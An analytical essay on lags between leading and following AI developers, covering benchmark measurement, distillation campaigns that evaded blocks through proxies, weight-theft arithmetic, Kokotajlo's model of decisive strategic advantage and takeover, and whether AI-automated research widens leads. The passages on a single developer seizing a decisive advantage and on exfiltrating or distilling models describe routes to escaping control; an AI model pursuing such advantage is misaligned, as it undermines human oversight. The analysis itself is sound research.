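A follower's lag can be measured as the number of days since the leader first had a model that scored at least as high as the follower's best model does today. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used this method with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with 337 points. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, 93 days earlier. By 3 December Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

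The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November. It grew by a day every day after that, because Kimi's score didn't change. If a follower releases a model every 120 days and is 60 days behind at each release, its lag ranges from 60 to 180 days and averages 120, twice the release-day figure.

How far behind models are at release also varies. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Two or three releases are too few to show a trend.

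All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The lead that matters in a contest is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which nobody can observe in advance. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), estimates both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. By the first measure, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. By the second, if the trend of Chinese models continued, they would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only in March 2027, eleven months after its launch (likely range nine to fourteen months). The two measures agree only if both sides improve at the same steady pace. If the leader has just jumped ahead, its lead is longer than the first measure suggests.

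The top score among AI models also rises in jumps, and a follower's score rarely matches a leading model's exactly, so the measured lag depends on which model you count from. Kimi K3 scored between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Its lag is 5.3 months counting from GPT-5.3-Codex and 4.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro. Raschka counts from the first model that scored at least as high as the follower, so his method tends to give the smaller figure.

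### The gaps in 2026

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure may therefore understate how far behind the open models were.

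The gap is wider for some skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks, but only models nearly seven months older in simulated attacks on whole networks. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

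The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between China and the United States. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro in December by Raschka's measure. The Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

The top American companies are much closer together. The table applies Raschka's method to the scores in Epoch AI's data, which run to May 2026.

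| Developer | Best model by May 2026 | Score | First model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 159.4 | The same model | 0 days |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 156.6 | The same model | 0 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 56 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April | 155.1 | Two models, 5 February | 62 days |

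Google DeepMind led in February, but OpenAI passed it two weeks later, and by 19 May Google DeepMind was 75 days behind. Outsiders could not be sure of the order or of who led, because the margins of error span about ten points and overlap for all four companies. The table also leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April within the Project Glasswing programme. Scaling01 estimates its score at 161, which would put Anthropic first.

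Chinese models have been further behind. Every model at the frontier of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026.

Kimi K3 then beat the best American models at designing web pages in a ranking based on user votes, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported, but it trailed them on broader indexes and in cyberattack tests. scaling01 found a lag of about a month and a half on the main index of Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to everyday coding and office tasks. The lag was about three months on the Progress Index and five on Epoch AI's. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment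 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of 41 known flaws in Chrome's software, it never gained full control of the target, while those models did so about 20 times.

Whether the United States already has a monopoly on frontier AI depends on how China's lag is measured as well as on the cutoff chosen. If a country within six months of the leader counts as able to build frontier AI, China qualifies by Raschka's measure but not by CAISI's.

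### What distorts the figures

Public tests cover only models that outsiders can use. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before its launch. A better estimate of a lag adds the time the leader held its model back before launch and subtracts the time the follower held back its own. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 back for 42 days and Moonshot had held Kimi K3.1 Pro back for 14, the lag of 93 days would become 93 + 42 − 14 = 121 days. Outsiders seldom know how long either company held its model back. Scaling01 thinks American companies also test for safety more thoroughly, which might add another month.

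A test is a poor measure of the gap between the best models when they get nearly everything right. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 looked almost equal on three mathematics contests, scoring 96–97% and 96–100%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Tripling the odds of a correct answer raises a score from 97% to 99% on an easy test, but from 50% to 75% on a harder one. Indexes such as Epoch AI's correct for this if they include some tests that are still hard.

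Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, on purpose or by accident. On tests that DeepSeek chose and reported, V4 Pro looked as good as American models two months older. CAISI, which had committed to its own set of tests in advance, found a gap of eight months. *How far behind are open models*, which uses about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks, similarly finds that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Some of that difference may have other causes. Testers often run open-weight models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. A few of the private tests may also have leaked to the makers of closed models. Still, two separate sets of evidence show the same pattern, so the longer lags are probably closer to the truth.

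Some benchmarks can make a distilled model look closer to the original than it is. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The smallest scored 84% on one set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97%, but only 34% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72%. Kimi K3's poor cyber results seemed to fit this pattern, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats them as support for a White House adviser's accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. The support is weak, because a developer that put little effort into cyber skills would get the same results.

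Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's average rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while the cyber gap measured by the British institute shrank. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. It finds that open-weight models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. But by the time a follower matches that model, the leader has usually released a better one, so followers can catch up faster by this measure without getting closer to the frontier. The evidence fits a gap of several months with no clear trend better than a steadily closing one.

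### Published research and staff who move

Chinese and open-weight developers have stayed this close with far less compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Factors other than compute must make up for most of that difference.

Published research is the easiest way for rivals to learn from a leader, and even a short description can be enough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI published little about the methods behind o1, but within months several developers had built their own reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some used several times less compute. Knowing that the approach worked also helped them, as it had helped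 later developers of the atomic bomb.

Publication helps leaders as well as followers. American companies read Chinese papers, and openly released models give them even more to study. Epoch AI points out that even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept working. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend more compute on experiments than on training their finished models, so they still have to do their own research despite what they learn from others.

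Staff spread knowledge that is never published. Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that researchers in Silicon Valley commonly discuss their employers' latest technical secrets with friends. Chinese companies share ideas more deliberately, by building on one another's published models. American rivals probably benefit most when people change employers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. This movement of people and ideas makes it hard for one American company to pull ahead of another, but it does much less to help China catch up with the United States.

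### Distillation, theft and independent discovery

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers but not the leader, which has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI thinks it can cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability several times over, though the evidence is patchy. A threefold saving would reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage to about 3.3-fold. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of R1's ability, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

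In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They hid their requests by sending them through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, and switched routes when one stopped working. They also had ways to spot answers that an American developer had deliberately spoiled. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

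*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which seems closer to the truth. Distillation works best for skills that a model's answers show in full. Lambert thinks it has become less important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where there is no teacher to copy. Distillation also can't take a developer past the model it copies. But scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the main Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute and data. Distillation could explain some of this, and so could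 tuning the models to the index's tests.

A rival that stole a model's weights, or parameters, would catch up with that model at once. A model the size of Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A thief who could send out 100 megabits per second unnoticed would need about two and a half days to copy them. A developer can make this harder by limiting how much data leaves its computers. There is much less public evidence of stolen frontier weights than of distillation, but thieves and victims both have reasons to keep quiet. In the best-known leak, someone with permission to use Meta's first Llama model posted its weights online in March 2023, about a week after Meta had started to share them with selected researchers.

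Developers also find the same ideas independently. DeepSeek's shortage of compute pushed it to invent ways to store a model's working memory in less space and to run reinforcement learning with less compute, and others have since adopted both. Most of the largest advances still came from companies with plenty of compute, such as Google with the transformer and OpenAI with reasoning models. It's hard to tell independent discovery from copying. DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after OpenAI first showed o1, and it probably drew on independent work, imitation of a published result and distillation. The American agencies say DeepSeek targeted the reasoning of American models to train R1.

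### Christiano's case for selling

Christiano expects a leading developer to sell access to its technology because the revenue pays for more research. A company that refuses to sell while its competitors trade with one another has less to spend each year and eventually has fewer inventions too. A company whose technology made it far more productive than everyone else could outgrow them by selling its products, with no need for secrecy.

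Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on research. One sells its best models and triples its research budget every year, while the other sells nothing and its investors keep its budget at $10 billion. After two years the first spends $90 billion a year, so the second has to get nine times as much out of every dollar to keep up. The argument for selling models is strongest when the whole economy is growing quickly, because investors who could afford the leading project one year might be too poor to fund it the next.

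Christiano agrees that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress sped up. His doubts are about companies, which start out as a much smaller part of the world economy.

### Kokotajlo's model of hidden innovations

Kokotajlo's 2019 post for AI Impacts uses a simple model to argue that, contrary to a common objection, a project could take over without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project discovers innovations and decides whether to publish or hide them. It can use its own discoveries and everything that others have published. The rest of the world may discover far more in total, but the leader can use whatever is published, so only the hidden discoveries separate it from its rivals.

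Suppose the world publishes 40 innovations a month, the leader hides 12 and the follower hides 8. The leader makes only a fifth of all discoveries, but it can use 52 new innovations a month while the follower can use 48. After a year the leader has 624 and the follower has 576, a gap of 48 innovations, or one month of the follower's progress. After two years the gap is 96 innovations, or two months, and it keeps growing for as long as both keep their secrets.

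If a fixed share of each project's hidden innovations becomes public every month, the leader loses more of them than its rivals do, so leaks reduce its advantage. At a leak rate of 5% a month, the gap grows by 4 innovations each month and shrinks by 5% of its size. These amounts are equal when the gap is 80 innovations, so it stops growing there. A lead of 150 would shrink towards 80.

| Leaks per month | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 2 years | Where the gap stops | The same in time |
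|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 96 | Never | No limit |
| 5% | 37 | 57 | 80 | About 40 days |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 40 | About 20 days |
| 25% | 15 | 16 | 16 | About 8 days |

The last column divides the gap by 60 because at that point each project gains the use of 60 innovations a month, including leaked ones. The longest lead, in months, equals the leader's share of all new discoveries minus the follower's share, divided by the monthly leak rate. Here the shares are 20% and 13.3%, so a leak rate of 5% gives a longest lead of 0.067 ÷ 0.05 = 1.3 months.

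In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later concluded that his original argument was wrong because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays the same. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in time shrinks. The same happens in the example, where the leader is 96 innovations ahead after two years without leaks. If everyone then starts to work ten times faster, the follower makes 480 innovations a month and needs six days to make those 96.

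He still thinks a company that did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He also imagines a company winning control of its government through lobbying and persuasion, so it never has to defeat a state. But the correction removes the most surprising part of the 2019 argument, that a project with a small share of the world's progress could build up a long lead just by keeping its work secret.

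### The model against the record

The model's results depend heavily on how fast secrets leak. If half of a leader's hidden innovations became known within four months, roughly the time between o1 and R1, the leak rate would be about 16% a month. The longest lead in the example would then be around 12 days. To stay four months ahead at that leak rate, the leader would have to make more than twice as many discoveries as everyone else combined. So if secrets leak that quickly, the objection Kokotajlo set out to answer applies again.

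Real lags are much longer than 12 days, so hidden ideas probably aren't the main reason for them. Epoch AI's average lag is four months. The roughly three months a follower needs to train a new model could account for most of that, and the leader's larger supply of compute could account for much of the rest. Kokotajlo's model includes neither training time nor the difference in compute. Both factors are a reason to pay more attention to chips than to secrecy when judging how long a lead can last. However, o1 may be a misleading case because OpenAI sold it to the public, and methods that a company uses only in-house should leak more slowly.

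Kokotajlo also assumed in 2019 that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research, because they depend on people. Distillation depends on people far less, since a follower can automate millions of requests, and stronger AI should make it easier to write the requests and sort the answers. But distillation works only on models the follower can access, so the leak rate depends on how much access the leader sells.

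His other main assumption was that a leading project could run on money from investors or a parent company for about five years. He pointed to DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year. At the rate Anthropic has since promised to buy compute, five years without sales would cost it around $400 billion, about three times its cash. In 2026 the investor Tunguz wrote that Anthropic was only then about to report its first profitable quarter. A company could hardly go long without sales on its own, though a government could fund a project that sold nothing.

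A developer might keep its best model to itself and sell the next best. How long it can do this depends on how far ahead it is. If it leads its nearest competitor by two months but holds each model back for three, customers can buy a model a month more advanced from that competitor. The model it sells also has to stay ahead of open-weight models, which cost much less, because few customers would pay more for a model that was no longer better. In tests by UK AISI, tasks that both models could do reliably cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mozilla's technology chief said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

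Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview comes close to this kind of partial hoarding. Its staff had the model from late February 2026, but Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch AI's index, came out 105 days later, in June. Scaling01 suspects that American developers held models back because of legal uncertainty about powerful cyber and weapons-related abilities, so the motive may not have been to protect a lead. Anthropic's revenue still grew fast while it sold models about five points weaker. A leader can therefore keep its best AI for its own use for at least three months, about as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's whole lag, without obvious harm to its business.

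## Whether a lead grows when AI does the research

A lead that stays the same in months can still grow in ability. Suppose one developer is three months ahead, and AI lets both it and its rival improve at ten times the old pace. The leader is still three months ahead, but three months now bring as much progress as thirty did before. Cotra made this argument, without the numbers, in June 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years.

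A lead measured in months can also grow if the leader speeds up before anyone else. A developer that starts three months ahead and then works at twice the old pace for a year makes as much progress as it used to make in 24 months. A follower that keeps to the old pace makes only 12 months' worth, so it ends the year 15 months behind. Cotra's argument holds even if the follower speeds up exactly as the leader did, three months later.

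### A simple model of the gap

The simplest model of AI that improves AI makes the rate of progress proportional to capability raised to a power *p*. If *C* is the leader's capability, then d*C*/d*t* = *k* × *C*^*p*, where *k* is a constant. A follower on the same path, *L* months behind, has the capability today that the leader had *L* months ago. The ratio of leader to follower then depends on *p*:

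- If *p* is below 1, percentage growth slows as capability rises, and the ratio shrinks towards 1.
- If *p* is exactly 1, both developers grow by the same percentage every month, and the ratio stays constant.
- If *p* is above 1, percentage growth speeds up. The formula gives infinite capability at a finite "singular date", and the ratio grows without limit until something outside the formula, such as a shortage of chips, slows the leader.

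For *p* = 2, capability is proportional to 1/*s*, where *s* is the number of months left before the singular date. When the leader has *s* months left, the follower has *s* + *L*, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is (*s* + *L*)/*s*. With a constant lead of three months, the ratio rises from 15/12 = 1.25 twelve months before the leader's singular date to 6/3 = 2 three months before it and 4/1 = 4 one month before it.

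A value of *p* slightly above 1 has much milder effects. The table compares four values of *p* for a three-month lead. In every case, the leader's capability initially grows by about 8% a month.

| Power *p* | Ratio at the start | After 9 months | After 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 1.1 | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

At *p* = 1.1 the singular date is ten years away, and the gap hardly changes in the first year. The four cases look almost the same at the start, when *p* = 2 has the smallest ratio.

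Real growth has to stop somewhere, and then the follower catches up. Suppose that in the *p* = 2 case no AI can exceed 48 times the leader's starting capability. The leader reaches this ceiling about a week before the singular date, when it is 13 times as capable as the follower. Three months later the follower reaches the ceiling too, and the two are equally capable. The leader's large advantage is therefore temporary unless it uses that advantage to stop the follower.

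Whether the ratio is the right measure depends on the contest. It probably matters a great deal in a contest between attack and defence, such as finding and patching software flaws. If the contest is to be first to reach some fixed level, such as the ability to design a particular weapon, only the lead in months matters.

Ord argues that growth towards a singular date is harder to achieve than models like this one imply. He calls the time it takes for better AI to improve research, and for that research to produce better AI, the generation time. Capability can't reach infinity on a finite date unless the generation time quickly approaches zero. But a lead can widen even if the generation time stays constant. Suppose each generation takes three months, and AI capability doubles in the first, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third. A developer one generation ahead would have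 twice its follower's capability, then four times, then eight times.

### What sets the power

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break *p* into parts that researchers can try to measure. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. In their baseline model, *p* for algorithmic efficiency is the sum of two terms:

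- the effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones, which can be positive or negative
- the effect of efficiency on AI capability, multiplied by the effect of capability on the rate of new discoveries

Suppose past discoveries contribute 0.3, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 1%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%. The sum is 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is below 1, so an acceleration would fade. If AI became more useful in research and that 0.5% rose to 0.9%, the sum would be 1.2, and progress would speed up even without additional staff or chips.

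Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the sum passes 1 if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, a model eight points better, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, would roughly double research productivity, but self-sustaining acceleration requires tripling it. They think the 9% has been rising recently and call the calculation rough, so it is weak evidence about 2027.

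Researchers also estimate *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and the amount of compute is fixed, *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* is. Cunningham and colleagues cite historical estimates from Ege Erdil and colleagues, then at Epoch AI, and from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. These suggest that software progress would not accelerate without AI taking over the research. Assuming AI does take over, Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6 in 2025, with a central estimate of 1.2.

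That range includes both fading and explosive acceleration. To convert *r* into *p*, we also need to know how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at once. If doubling the researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by about 1.5, an *r* of 1.2 gives a *p* of about 1.1, and an *r* of 3.6 gives about 1.4. On these figures, *p* = 2 is an extreme case that is useful for showing how a lead can widen but too explosive to be a central forecast.

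### Anthropic's faster progress

The most detailed outside study of whether AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

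The public part of the case depends mostly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

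METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration within a year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redactions thus protect whatever lead Anthropic has and make that lead harder for others to measure.

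If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) derives this in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but didn't take part in the study.

1. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If compute supplied 40% of the old progress and grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply 160% instead of 60%, or about 2.7 times as much. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
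2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the amount of compute for experiments is fixed, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, she thinks, it takes about a tenfold speed-up in labour to keep the new pace.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. People are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, but the agreement is notable. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa had reached a lower figure, arguing that coding agents alone gave a speed-up of more than twofold. He based this on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one version of his model, where better coding is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers write code at least 23 times as fast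 but get only 2.75 times as much done.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not because of current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

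Anthropic may have doubled its pace simply because it benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year or more after OpenAI did. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that now covers METR's study, that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If AI's help had caused a further doubling for the whole industry, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

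On that reading, Anthropic first sped up as a follower catching up. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, so the dispute is about why the faster pace has lasted through 2026. METR bases its answer on the evidence Anthropic redacted. METR's access to internal data is a good reason to give its answer more weight than a reading of public scores, but the industry-wide figure of 1.4 gives nostalgebraist some support.

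### OpenAI's training loss and Google's steady index

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does this. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast.

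This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. The earlier rate is therefore unusually low. The sample of code is also small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it.

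gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that ordinary human research could explain the drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In around March 2026 it applied two years of accumulated ideas to a new model, and it could then use a large stock of computing power that earlier models had left idle. This account fits the timing well, and anyone who wants to credit AI has to show why it is insufficient. It also predicts that the loss will soon fall more slowly, because a developer can use up a backlog only once.

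Broader measures of OpenAI's progress haven't jumped in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers tentatively suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a large improvement in prediction need not produce an equal improvement in test scores.

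Google DeepMind's account is harder to interpret. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November.

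The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a developer may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old pace. Google may also have changed its mind in November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking imprecisely. If the two companies had been equally fast, and Anthropic then doubled its pace while Google kept its old one, Anthropic would have gained twelve months on Google between October 2025 and October 2026. Either the companies' internal measures are not comparable or a large gap has opened between them, and the public can't yet tell which.

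### Forecasts of automated research

METR's study changed several forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), every forecaster now thinks that AI good enough to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down by a lot. Before the update, the forecaster with the earliest date had given only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The forecasters also now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

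Their update rests mainly on the estimate that AI is already speeding up one developer, so it does not independently confirm that estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a similar forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's own data and expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Mowshowitz also reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A simple model by Kwa from February 2026, listed in METR's *Notes*, had put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. A shift of several years within nine months suggests that forecasters are learning a lot and that their current dates may move again.

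Having AI do all the research would not guarantee a growing lead. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress could still slow if each discovery made the next one hard enough to find. In a separate note on the paper, METR (2026) lists shortages of data, compute and experiments among what could end an acceleration early. Its researchers don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

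In the worked estimate, this evidence mainly affects the probability of a fast takeoff. With fast and slow takeoffs equally likely, the chance of a single decisive AI was 0.122, nearly all of it from the fast case. Raising the chance of a fast takeoff to 70% gives 0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.004, or about 0.17. The change is moderate because the estimate already treated a fast takeoff as quite likely.

### Compute and other brakes

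Suppose a research project takes ten days of thinking and coding, plus ten days of waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 11 days instead of 20, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even infinitely fast thinking and coding would only halve the time. Better AI might exceed this limit by choosing experiments more carefully or by learning as much from smaller ones.

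Nobody has settled how far research labour can replace computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour could easily replace research compute under one set of assumptions, but could replace hardly any under another, which accounts for experiments having to grow with the largest models. A rapid acceleration on existing chips is much more plausible if the first result is right.

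A shortage of compute slows every developer, but it may still widen a lead. Suppose research output equals the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. A follower with as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute then produces about 32% as much research. Once AI does the research, labour also depends on compute, because a developer needs chips to run its AI researchers. The same follower then has a tenth of both and produces 10% as much. The change is smaller between developers with similar amounts of compute. By Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, Anthropic used about 68% as much compute as OpenAI, so in this model its output relative to OpenAI's would fall from about 82% to 68%. Automated research therefore seems more likely to widen the gap between the United States and China than the gaps between the leading American companies.

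Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to gw. AI researchers can improve the plan for the next run, but the developer still has to either wait for the current run to finish or abandon it. Some improvements, such as those to tools and later stages of training, can reach users sooner. The generation time could therefore shrink to weeks for some kinds of progress but stay at months for others.

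Shortages of other inputs, such as data, could replace compute as the main limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If large models behave similarly, AI that designs better algorithms but can't obtain or produce better data would speed up progress less than one might expect. But the models tested were far smaller than frontier models, and AI can also help write, filter and check data.

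The need for human judgement may also limit the pace of research. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. If people still have to choose the goals, they may become the slowest part of the process. This limit could disappear quickly if models get better at choosing goals, whereas data centres and chip factories will still take years to build.

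### Followers who speed up too

In the growth model, the follower already speeds up because its own AI does its research. It falls further behind in ability only because its AI is weaker than the leader's at any given moment. If the follower could use the leader's best AI for research, the result would be very different.

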